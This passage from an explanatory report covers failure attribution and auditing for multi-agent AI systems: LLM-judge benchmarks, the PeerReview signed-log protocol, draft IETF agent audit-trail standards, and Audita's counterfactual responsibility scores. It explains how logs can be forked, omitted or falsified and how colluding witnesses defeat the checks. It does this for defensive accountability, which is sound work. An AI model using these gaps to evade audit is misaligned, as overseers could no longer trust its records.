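| Causal graph (CHIEF) | Magentic-One logs, with the correct answer | 77.6% | 29.3% |
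| Causal graph (CHIEF) | CaptainAgent logs, with the correct answer | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Spread of errors (EMFA) | Magentic-One logs, without the correct answer | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Spread of errors (EMFA) | CaptainAgent logs, without the correct answer | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Trained model (ASCon) | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

"The correct answer" means the right answer to the original question, such as €35, not the agent at fault. An accident investigator often, but not always, knows what the right outcome would have been, so both conditions are realistic.

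EMFA identifies the correct agent in about 69% of all 184 logs and the correct step in about 45%. This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, but its lead over CHIEF is small. With only 58 Magentic-One logs, a difference of 3.45 percentage points is two logs. The two teams also used different language models in their main tests. Developers have tuned several methods against the same public logs, so some of the progress may come from learning how three particular experts assign blame.

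A different caution applies to ASCon's scores, because TracerTraj looks like an easier test than Who&When for naming the agent. The old step-by-step judge finds the right agent in 68% of cases on TracerTraj, compared with about 32% in the original tests on Who&When, though the judges may have used different models. ASCon still does better than the other methods on TracerTraj, where the best of them reached 75% for the agent and 53% for the step.

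When a log is long, rerunning the failed task can work better than reasoning about the log. FAMAS, which reruns the task many times and compares the runs statistically, found the step at fault in 41% of the Magentic-One logs when it had the correct answer. Wang and colleagues, who report this figure alongside their own results, say FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens per log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. That much computation may be acceptable after a serious accident if the auditor can safely run the task again.

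A larger test set should make the comparisons more reliable. Who&When Pro has about 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). It includes teams that debate and teams that work as a pipeline, and it has both natural failures and ones that researchers planted. Planting an error lets the experimenter know which agent is at fault, but the data can also reveal where the error is, so *BLADE* (2026) removes the revealing data before testing.

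For now, such a judge is useful for deciding where an investigator should look first. Even in the best Who&When results, it picks the wrong step about half the time, so a company that relied on it to discipline an employee or pay a claim would often be acting on a mistake.

### What the auditor gains from seeing inputs

The logs in Who&When mostly contain the agents' outputs and leave out the instructions and context each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the 184 logs and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the fault from outputs alone. They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems. A program placed between the agents and their language models recorded every request and response, and each run comes with a copy of the system that researchers can restart.

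They then removed information and measured how much worse the judge performed. The judge here was a language model that could look up individual steps as needed and was given the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests.

| What the judge could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No information about the system's design and configuration | 57% | 23% |
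| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 76% in step accuracy and 22% in agent accuracy. These are relative gains from the first row to the last, so they combine the effect of inputs with that of information about the system. When everything else was already available, restoring the inputs raised step accuracy by 11 percentage points and agent accuracy by 10.

In the medicine chain, for example, an auditor can't tell from the prescribing agent's output alone whether the agent ignored an allergy or never received that information. The form it was given would settle this, but when the agents belong to different companies, confidentiality may prevent the auditor from seeing such inputs.

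*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant details while keeping the context of each call improved all six attribution methods tested. An auditor should therefore collect the inputs but be selective about what the judge reads.

Chen and colleagues also tested replay. Their system proposed up to three suspects, reran the task as far as the suspected step, steered the agent away from the mistake and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The researchers limited the replay to three steps because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not lead to success. This kind of replay shows that a step went wrong locally, but the definition of a decisive error requires more than that.

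Early errors are hard to find even with a complete transcript. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% for faults in the last third of the run but 8% for faults in the first third. A planner's bad decision at the start may look harmless until much later, so judges looking for the earliest decisive error have to search the part of the log where they are least accurate.

### When the checker takes the blame

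TraceElephant also defines the fault differently. Its failure step is the earliest step after which every possible continuation of the run would fail. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it, so the blame moves to the checker. In the museum example, Chen and colleagues would blame the checker at step 5, while Zhang and colleagues would blame the web agent at step 2.

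The rule makes sense for repairs. Agents that browse the web sometimes return outdated or wrong information, so a designer adds a checker. If the checker approves everything, fixing it will also prevent failures that begin elsewhere.

The rule is much more questionable as a way to decide who answers for harm, because it depends on who had the job of checking. Within one company, the agents' instructions may establish who had that job, and TraceElephant includes them, but contracts between companies may not assign it. In the medicine chain, the pharmacy agent would be at fault under the rule only if someone had explicitly told it to check allergies.

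The rule also rewards anyone who places a checker downstream. The diagnostic company could make the same omission every day, and the pharmacy would be responsible for each one it failed to catch. If the checker is the pharmacist, the rule makes them a liability sink, a person held liable for errors that others made.

The formal definition doesn't fully match the rule, either. The calculator in the museum example had no duty to check prices, but it might have opened the museum's site by chance and noticed the change. If every possible continuation counts, the run was recoverable until the final answer, whatever each agent's job was. The annotators therefore had to judge which recoveries they could reasonably expect. Their independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

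Scores on Who&When and TraceElephant therefore measure slightly different skills. A judge that always found the first uncorrected mistake would do well on one but lose points on the other whenever a checker had failed.

### When several agents fail together

Both definitions identify one agent and one step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several agents made mistakes in many of their logs, and that the annotators had to choose the most severe mistake, which was sometimes a subjective decision.

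Joint failures are a problem for the decisive-error definition. In the museum example, correcting either the web agent's error or the checker's would have made the run succeed. Both errors therefore qualify, and the definition selects the web agent's by convention because it came first, even though the web agent is no more a cause of the failure than the checker is.

Now suppose that there is no checker and the calculator also forgets the child's ticket. Correcting only the price gives €30 and correcting only the addition gives €29, so neither produces €35. The set of decisive errors is therefore empty, even though two agents made mistakes. It would also be empty for the two false all-clears sent to the pharmacy, a case the NESS condition could handle.

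The definition also identifies no agent when a failure has no single point of origin. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that the failure can then be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Better records would not help in this case, although they would when a trace is fragmented across organisations.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the search for a single culprit. A task can often succeed in several ways, and people who expect different strategies will find fault with different steps. The paper therefore has a judge give a set of plausible explanations, with reasons, and compares the set with the judgements of human experts. The disagreement among annotators gives this proposal some support, although they may disagree partly because long logs are hard to read. A set of explanations is also less useful to an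 insurer, who still has to decide which to act on.

*DCFA* (2026) keeps a single culprit for joint failures. If no single correction rescues the run, it redefines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In the version of the museum example without a checker, that would be the wrong price, because correcting it leaves the total €5 off, while correcting the addition leaves it €6 short. But a difference of one euro is a weak reason to put no blame on the calculator. Who&When Pro makes a smaller change, allowing more than one acceptable answer for some runs, as *DeFA* (2026) notes.

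Jiang and colleagues define the task so that any number of agents can be at fault, each with its own steps and types of error, but their results of 81.0% and 63.3% come from the version with one responsible agent and one key step. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested CHIEF on failures that build up from a series of small deviations.

VerifyMAS is the clearest attempt to name several culprits, but the task remains hard. Qiao and colleagues use F1 scores, which fall when a judge misses a culprit or accuses an innocent agent, so their figures can't be compared with the accuracies above. On Aegis-Bench, a test set that allows several faulty agents per run, VerifyMAS raised GPT-4.1's score for naming faulty agents from 37 to 50 out of 100. Its score for matching each agent with the right type of error rose only from 7.4 to 7.6, and specially trained models reached only about 12 on that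 task.

The method can also flag too many agents. On Who&When, which labels one agent as at fault in each log, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's agent score from 56 to 43, and Qiao and colleagues concede that their approach may be less conservative in some runs. Even a correct list would not show how much each agent contributed to the failure. Audita, which its developers compared with judges of this kind, is designed to measure this by giving each step a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1.

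## PeerReview: organisations that check one another's records

When the agents belong to different companies, there is no single transcript that everyone accepts. The companies could send all their logs to a central auditor, but they would first have to agree on whom to trust with them. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) showed how to do without a central auditor by having each participant keep its own log and the others check it.

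PeerReview is older than AI agents. Its creators designed it for computer networks that span several organisations, such as the system that routes Internet traffic between providers. They call each participating computer a node. In the examples below, each node is one company's system.

### Logs, signatures and witnesses

Each node records every message it sends or receives, in order. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as "sent" or "received") and a content cₖ. The node also calculates a hash of the entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it:

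hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ))

H is the hash function, and || means that the data are joined end to end. Each hash depends on the previous one, forming a hash chain, so a change to entry 50 also changes the hash of every later entry.

If a log is protected only by a hash chain, the company that keeps it can change entry 50 and then recalculate all the later hashes. PeerReview therefore requires every node to give signed hashes to others. The sender of a message attaches a signature on the sequence number and hash of its log entry, and the recipient returns a similar signature with its acknowledgement. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect changes, because a rewritten log will contradict signatures that other companies already hold.

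Every node also has witnesses, a set of other nodes that check it. Anyone who receives a node's signatures forwards them to its witnesses, which regularly fetch the new part of the node's log and compare it with the signatures. The witnesses then replay the log from a saved state, feeding the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the node's program and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so any difference proves that the node did not follow its program. The witnesses make this evidence available to everyone else.

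Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that in a network of independent organisations, each could act as a witness for its direct partners. Customers could do the same for a service they depend on.

### Company B denies receiving an instruction

Suppose company B runs a warehouse with space for 10 pallets. Company A's agent sends B the instruction "reserve 8 spaces". B gives the spaces to someone else and later claims the instruction never arrived.

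A recorded the instruction as entry 41 of its log and sent it with a signature on that entry. If B followed the protocol, it recorded the receipt as, say, entry 107 and returned a signature on that entry. A knew what entry 107 should contain, so it could immediately check that B's signature covered the instruction.

A can settle the dispute with this acknowledgement. B's witnesses ask for the log up to entry 107. If B removes or changes the instruction, the log's hashes will no longer match the hash B signed. If B produces the true log, it admits it received the instruction, and the replay will show that its program should have reserved the spaces.

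B might instead have refused to acknowledge the instruction. In that case, A sends the signed instruction to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. If the original message was lost, B can accept it now and avoid suspicion. If B stays silent, the witnesses mark B as suspected, and other companies can refuse to deal with it until it answers.

However, nobody can prove that B had the message before it acknowledged it, because networks sometimes lose or delay messages. If B receives the instruction, gives the spaces away anyway and acknowledges the instruction an hour later, the records will show only that it arrived too late. PeerReview can establish that B received the instruction, but it may not establish whether B received it in time, which an insurer would want to know.

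The same procedure protects B from a false accusation. A cannot forge B's signature, so A cannot produce B's acknowledgement of an instruction that A never sent. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same researchers, calls disputes like this, in which two nodes accuse each other, "he-said-she-said situations".

### Company B shows different histories to A and C

Now suppose that B promises 8 spaces to A and 5 to company C, although it has only 10. To hide this, B splits its log after entry 106. One branch contains its dealings with A and the other its dealings with C. Each branch is a valid hash chain, and neither shows any overbooking.

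A and C both forward B's signatures to B's witnesses. The one from A covers entry 108, where B promised 8 spaces, and the one from C covers entry 110, where B promised 5. The witnesses ask B for one continuous series of entries that matches both signatures. B cannot produce one, because entries 108 and 110 are on different branches.

B could avoid this problem by recording both promises in a single log, but then the replay would expose B. After reserving 8 spaces, the reference program has 2 left, so it would have made C wait.

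C might try to protect B by not forwarding B's signature. C's witnesses make this difficult, because they search C's log for signatures from other nodes and pass them on. C would also have to falsify its own log, and so risk being exposed.

### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview has two verdicts. To expose a node means to have proof that it misbehaved, while to suspect a node means that it has not yet answered a message or a request for its log. Haeberlen and colleagues prove three guarantees:

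- If a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node will eventually suspect it and will continue to do so.
- If a node breaks the protocol and this affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one faulty node among those that sent the offending message or passed on its effects.
- No correct node will ever expose another correct node or suspect it forever.

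The second guarantee does not ensure that the original culprit is found. If B and C collude, the others may be able to expose only C, even if B misbehaved first. The guarantee also excludes misbehaviour that never affects a correct node.

The third guarantee holds because exposing a node requires evidence that anyone can check, and dishonest witnesses cannot fabricate such evidence against a correct node. One kind of evidence is a set of the node's signatures that no single log could match. Witnesses cannot obtain such a set from a correct node because it keeps only one log and nobody else can sign for it. The other kind is a replay of the log that produces different outputs, which cannot happen with a correct node because it runs the same deterministic program as its witnesses. Dishonest witnesses can still ignore a fault.

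These guarantees depend on several assumptions. Programs must be deterministic, and a message must eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying. The hash function and signatures must be secure, and each node must have one identity that it cannot exchange for another. Witnesses need the reference program, and either the node or at least one of its witnesses must be correct. If a node and all its witnesses are dishonest, PeerReview may miss a fault, but it still won't accuse a correct node.

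### What the checking costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file server, a video-streaming network and a peer-to-peer email service. In one test, three email nodes falsely reported that a stored item did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answers, even though the user who had stored the item and the user who requested it were never online at the same time.

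Signatures increased the time for an empty request to the file server from 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters over the Internet. Replays had a larger effect. With two witnesses per server, each server had to do its own work and repeat that of two others, so its capacity fell to about a third. During short bursts of requests, it could recover most of the lost capacity by postponing the replays.

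In the email service, five witnesses per node increased network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A year's log would take up less than 125 gigabytes per node.

The number of witnesses also limits the size of the network. If up to 10% of 10,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 1,000 witnesses to be certain that at least one is not faulty. Ten per node are enough if the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses. The researchers estimated that the email service could grow to about 130 nodes with the full guarantee, and to more than 10,000 if the designers also accepted a one-in-a-million chance of missing any given fault. The calculation assumes that witnesses are chosen at random, but companies that witness for their business partners may share interests with them.

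### What fails for AI agents

The first problem is replaying a language model's run exactly. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, explain that an auditor can reproduce the output exactly if they control the model's weights and the rest of the software, and run the replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. When a server processes several requests together, it may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change the output. If another company hosts the model, Du and Chen can only repeat the run several times and calculate a statistical result.

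In PeerReview, any difference between the replay and the log counts as proof of a fault. If a model merely phrased its answer differently during the replay, witnesses would expose a company that had done nothing wrong, which would violate the third guarantee.

A company could avoid this problem by logging the model's answer as an input, just as PeerReview logs clock times. The witnesses would then replay only the ordinary software around the model, and would not have to run the model again. But the company could invent a convenient answer and log that instead. Witnesses cannot tell from the log alone whether an outside input is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. If the model's provider signed each answer, the company could no longer invent one, but the provider would have to take part in the scheme.

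Confidentiality is another obstacle. Witnesses can inspect the past and present states of the program they check, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise designers to leave out any part that handles private information in readable form. This worked for the email service because the messages were encrypted and witnesses had to check only how the nodes stored and forwarded them. In the medicine chain, however, witnesses need to check the private information itself. They would also need a copy of each company's software, which the company may regard as a trade secret.

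A bad decision can pass even a perfect replay. If the prescribing agent's reference program also treats a blank allergy field as "no allergy", the replay will match and every witness will pass the company. PeerReview would provide useful evidence that the field was blank when the form arrived, but not that the prescription was a mistake. Haeberlen and colleagues call this the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Their example is a storage network that lets users contribute any amount of space, so a user can contribute nothing without breaking a rule.

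An auditor can still use the signed logs without the replay. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest replacing the replay with another form of checking where that suits the application better. For instance, a court could inspect the secure record of an electronic voting system after a disputed election. Similarly, a doctor or an insurer could examine an AI agent's log.

### Standards for agent logs

Companies need a common format and shared identifiers to compare their logs. Most proposals for AI agents have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors update it. Submission doesn't mean the IETF endorses the draft.

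*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the most relevant draft for audits across companies. In one of its examples, which has the same problem as the medicine chain, a user asks for a cheap flight, gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and can't tell which of the three agents involved was at fault.

Under their proposal, every request carries a trace identifier for the whole task and a parent identifier for the preceding event. It also identifies the acting agent and the person or organisation it acts for. Each participant writes these details into its own records, so an auditor can later put the records in order without a central system that observes everything. The records cover conversations, actions, the delegation of authority, and changes in what an agent is allowed to do.

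For stronger evidence, a participant can register a record with a transparency log, an append-only log that issues receipts. The receipt prevents the participant from later denying that the record existed. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that registration does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

Shared identifiers also reveal business information. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, a recipient can learn roughly how large a task is and which agents took part before it, so a supplier might discover its customer's other suppliers. They suggest encrypting the identifiers for particular auditors, or replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the organisation.

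*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies the format of each record in more detail. Every record includes the hash of the previous one, but signatures are optional. Before an agent in a high-risk system changes anything outside itself, it must record that it has permission, and it then makes a second record of the result. This could help an investigator distinguish a check made before the action from one added afterwards.

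Sharif's format offers weaker protection than PeerReview against a dishonest company. For higher levels of trust, he recommends that something other than the agent write the records, but a gateway run by the same company would qualify. The company could then rewrite the whole chain unless it had placed a hash or timestamp with an outside party, which Sharif recommends but does not always require. His verification procedure also checks only one session at a time, so B could record its promise to A in one session and its promise to C in another, and both sessions would pass.

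Two other proposals show how unsettled this work is. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026) describes the problem of delegation between organisations without choosing a technical solution. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a rival log format, and its March version expired in September 2026.

| Standard or proposal | What it gives an auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | An identifier that passes between systems with each request | In use, but lacks the identity and permission details that agents need |
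| OpenTelemetry | Tools for collecting traces and common names for recorded events | In use for ordinary software; the project still labelled its conventions for AI agents as under development in 2025 |
| OAuth 2.0 token exchange | Evidence that one party delegated access to another | Published IETF standard |
| SCITT | Transparency logs with receipts | IETF working-group draft |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Links between user requests, delegation and actions | Individual draft, updated in September 2026 |
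| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | A common record format with a hash chain | Individual draft, updated in August 2026 |

A company can therefore pass trace identifiers to its partners today, but no agreed standard exists for linking them to an agent's authority. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a meeting to form an IETF working group on this problem, with support from participants at Ericsson and Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. Later that month, participants at a session on communication between agents strongly supported forming a group on that subject but rejected its initial scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

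### Proving a fact without disclosing the log

PeerReview hashes the content of each entry before adding it to the chain, so a company can prove that its log contains a particular entry without revealing the content of the others. For example, B can give an auditor the full content of entry 107 and only the content hashes of the other entries. The auditor recalculates the chain and checks that it ends in a hash that B signed earlier. The auditor still learns the number and types of the other entries.

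A Merkle tree does the same with less data and hides more. Suppose B has eight entries. It hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs to make four hashes, and repeats this until one remains, called the root. B gives the signed root to other companies. To prove later that entry 3 is in the log, B discloses that entry and the three hashes for entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with those three hashes, and checks that this produces the root. For a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. Audita's sealed record also uses Merkle trees.

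Zero-knowledge proofs can establish facts about many hidden entries at once. B could prove that the promises in its log never exceeded 10 spaces, without disclosing any customer or booking. The parties have to express the fact as an exact calculation, which is easy when counting pallets but much harder when judging whether a prescription was reasonable.

Hashes don't always keep data secret. Sharif replaces inputs and outputs with hashes and argues that nobody can reverse them. That is true of long, unpredictable texts, but an allergy field has few likely values. An outsider could hash "none", "penicillin" and other common entries until one matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing would prevent this, but Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering a hash still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

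The company must also keep the original data. If the diagnostic company registers only a hash of its form and later deletes the form, an auditor can no longer find out whether the allergy field was blank. Sharif allows companies to erase a record's content on request for privacy reasons, leaving a marker that shows an investigator only that the record existed.

None of these proofs shows that the log is complete or true. If B never records its promise to C, a proof that the recorded promises stay below 10 will be valid even though the warehouse is overbooked. C can reveal the omission only if it has a signed acknowledgement from B and is willing to show it.

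## Audita: grading responsibility from signed records

A signed log can prove that the diagnostic company sent a form with a blank allergy field, but not how much the blank mattered. Language-model judges are used to estimate this, but they don't verify the logs they are given and usually attribute the failure to one participant. In August 2026, Du and Chen of Duke University published Audita, a design that analyses causes using only messages whose origin it has verified. It gives every participant a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1.

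Audita was designed with factories and warehouses in mind, where an AI system directs machines from several vendors. Suppose planning agents A and B can both give orders to a driverless vehicle, and a supervising agent, C, has to stop the vehicle when a person enters its path. A different company supplies each agent. A and B both order the vehicle to drive too fast, and either order alone would be enough to cause a collision. C never sends a stop command, and the vehicle hits a worker.

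### From signed messages to a verdict

Every message in Audita includes its author, the content, the earlier messages the author is acting on, the intended effect, and a signature. The system rejects any order that cites nothing, and recipients must acknowledge every delivery. A citation counts as an admission that the author acted on the cited message. If A's order cites a request for an urgent delivery, an auditor doesn't have to infer the link from the timing.

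Audita puts everyone's messages into one shared record, which a recorder seals in blocks, whereas in PeerReview each organisation keeps its own log. Where several companies are involved, Du and Chen suggest that the operator, the vendors and the insurer all sign each block, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. After an accident, Audita classifies each message as certified, suspect (it fails a check) or missing (other records mention it), and counts only certified messages as evidence.

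The operator defines the harm as a condition that is either true or false, such as "a vehicle came within half a metre of a person". Audita follows the citations backwards from the harm and collects the messages that led to it, together with the duties in force at the time.

The next stage, the production gate, removes orders that had no effect on the world. If somebody had locked B's controls before the accident, B's order would have changed nothing. B might still have broken a rule by sending it, but Audita would assign B zero responsibility for the collision. The transcript could look the same whether or not the controls were locked, so the gate also needs a record of what the machines did.

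Audita then applies a counterfactual test to the orders that remain. It can test an omission the same way, as long as someone registered a duty to act. C had a duty to halt the vehicle, so its failure to do so is included in the model as an event. In the simulated factory, Du and Chen work out what C should have done by giving the recorded sensor reports to an approved supervisor program.

Finally, Audita replays the incident with the supposed cause changed. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by at least a preset margin, Audita withdraws the claim. Where exact replay is possible, this prevents it from reporting a false cause, although it may still miss a real one.

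The verdict on each participant has four parts, which come from the law of negligence:

- Duty: the rules that applied to the participant.
- Breach: the rules it broke.
- Causation: its degree of responsibility, with the replay as evidence.
- Harm: what happened and how severe it was.

This format can show that a participant broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or helped cause the harm without breaking a rule. Du and Chen offer the verdict as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, and leave them to divide legal liability.

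### How Halpern and Pearl define a cause

Neither planner counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test, because either order alone was enough to produce the outcome. The same was true of the two false all-clears sent to the pharmacy. The definition of "actual causation" developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handles such cases. It covers the causes of one particular event, not general claims such as "speeding causes accidents".

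Audita uses the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed. Let X* be a set of events that may have caused the harm, and W* a set of other facts that the auditor holds fixed. X* is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The events in X* and the harm all happened.
2. If the events in X* had been different, while everything in W* stayed as it really was, the harm would not have happened.
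3. No smaller part of X* passes the same test.

W* is often empty. Halpern illustrates its use with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but Billy's rock never actually hit it. If the auditor holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. X* therefore contains Suzy's throw, and W* contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would still break the bottle without it, whatever else the auditor holds fixed.

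Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turned this yes-or-no test into a degree of responsibility. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give the form of the measure that fits the newer definition of cause, and Audita uses the same formula:

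ρ = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)

|X*| is the number of events that have to change, and |W*| is the number of facts held fixed. The auditor uses the smallest total that works. An event that belongs to no cause gets 0, and a participant that sent several messages gets the highest degree among them. In the 11–0 election, six voters have to switch for the other candidate to win, so X* has six members, W* is empty and the degree is again 1/6.

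The formula gives Suzy 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. Audita would give her 1, because its production gate removes Billy's throw before the test and leaves nothing to hold fixed. For the same reason, W* is empty in all the accident types that Du and Chen constructed, so the formula becomes 1/|X*|. They prove that in such cases Audita also identifies the same causes as the NESS condition, which lawyers already know. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had found conditions under which an earlier version of the definition agrees with a version of NESS.

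### Two wrong orders and a missing halt

The factory accident happens if A or B sends a wrong order and C fails to halt the vehicle. Correcting C's mistake alone would have prevented it, so X* contains only C, and C's degree is 1. For A, the smallest correction that works changes both planners' orders, so X* contains A and B, and each gets 1/2. The auditor can't pair A with C instead, because correcting C is enough without A.

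Only C would be responsible under the decisive-error definition used in Who&When, since no other single correction prevents the accident. Audita also assigns responsibility to the planners, but to a lower degree.

The same grading applies to joint omissions. Suppose a second supervisor, D, also failed to act. If either supervisor's halt would have stopped the vehicle, C and D each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If stopping the vehicle required both halts, each has a degree of 1/2. Alechina and colleagues describe the second pattern in team plans. When a plan needs several tasks and nobody does any of them, each omission has a smaller degree than it would if it were the only one.

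The degrees for A, B and C add up to 2. An insurer who wants shares that add up to 1 can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group. If the three agents make their mistakes one after another, each agent's share is the fraction of possible orders in which its mistake completes the accident. C's mistake does so in four of the six orders, A's only in the order C, A, B, and B's only in the order C, B, A. The shares are therefore 4/6 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

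| Agent | Mistakes in X* | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Share of €60,000 in compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | 1/2 | 1/6 | €10,000 |
| B | A and B | 1/2 | 1/6 | €10,000 |
| C | C | 1 | 2/3 | €40,000 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | €60,000 |

The degree of responsibility is more useful for preventing the next accident. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, because a component with a degree of 1 can decide the outcome alone. The factory's manager would see that the outcome depended on C and might add a second supervisor.

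Shapley shares divide a total among agents. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain that no other method meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total blame, renaming the agents changes nothing, and an agent that adds at least as much to every possible group's blame in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in the first. Halving the degrees would make them add up to 1, but it would charge C €30,000 and the planners €15,000 each, which differs from the Shapley division and doesn't meet these conditions.

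Their full method also considers what the agents believed and how costly coordination would have been, both of which the table omits. They also note that courts don't always begin with shares. An injured person can sometimes claim the full amount from one defendant, who then has to recover part of it from the others. Shapley shares could help settle the dispute among the defendants.

Neither number measures moral blame. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations a person considered possible. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10 if they consider every rifle equally likely to have the live bullet.

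Audita calculates degrees of responsibility, but it relies on duties to separate careless parties from innocent ones. Suppose a dispatcher passed the planners' orders to the vehicle unchanged. Removing the dispatcher's message would have prevented the accident, so the dispatcher would get a degree of 1, twice that of the planners who made the mistakes. Audita labels the dispatcher a "conduit" and finds that it breached no duty, but an insurer who looked only at the degrees would suspect the wrong company.

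### Testing Audita on failed maths problems

In their first experiment, Du and Chen gave GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, to a team with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combines the solvers' answers and a verifier. The aggregator had a duty to combine the answers by a fixed rule. They generated three sets of 480 cases, planted faults in them and used replay to check who was responsible for each failure. They then measured how far each method's degrees were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect score. These are the results with Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over the three sets:

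| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log at once | 0.589 |
| Counterfactual test that changes one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita did slightly better without the answers because a solver can follow all its duties and still get a problem wrong. The version with the answers counts this as a breach, but the experiment's definition of responsibility doesn't. However, the difference of 0.011 is smaller than the variation between the three sets.

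Du and Chen expected few failures to have joint causes, but a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility in 138 of 145 failed runs. They give the range across the sets as 95 to 98%, although their count for one set, 43 of 47, is 91%. The overlap is partly due to the aggregator's job of catching errors. An agent with that job becomes a cause of almost every error that gets through, as the checker did in TraceElephant. A judge that names only one culprit will then give an incomplete answer in nearly every case.

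### CulpaBench and the accidents without a culprit

For the second experiment, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 accidents in a simulated factory with several robots. They based the situations on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American workplace safety agencies. The simulation always runs the same way, so they could remove any order, rerun the simulation and see whether the accident still happened.

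| Situation (300 accidents each) | Judge's error | Shapley error | Audita's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, either of them sufficient | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Two orders, one of which had no effect | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0 |
| An order halted before another caused the accident | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| A required halt that nobody sent | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |
| A wrong order passed along a chain | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

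The first two situations have identical transcripts and differ only in whether the second order took effect. Any method that uses only the transcript must therefore give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Audita distinguishes them using the production gate. It also assigned exactly the right degrees of responsibility for all 579 accidents in a further sample that combined the situations at random.

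Du and Chen included 300 accidents that no participant had caused. Audita blamed nobody for them, but the judges named a culprit every time, in all three formats described earlier, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This is a serious fault in a tool for investigators, because confidently blaming a participant for a genuine accident creates the kind of liability sink that Porter and colleagues warned about.

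Another test used 74 accidents in which a robot started during maintenance because an agent had failed to halt it beforehand. Audita was right every time, while the judges blamed an innocent participant in 67 to 100% of runs. The judges did better when the list of suspects included the agent that had failed to act, so some of their errors came from the list rather than from poor reasoning. Audita works without that agent being listed as a suspect, but only if the agent's duty to halt the robot is in its register.

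### How much the experiments prove

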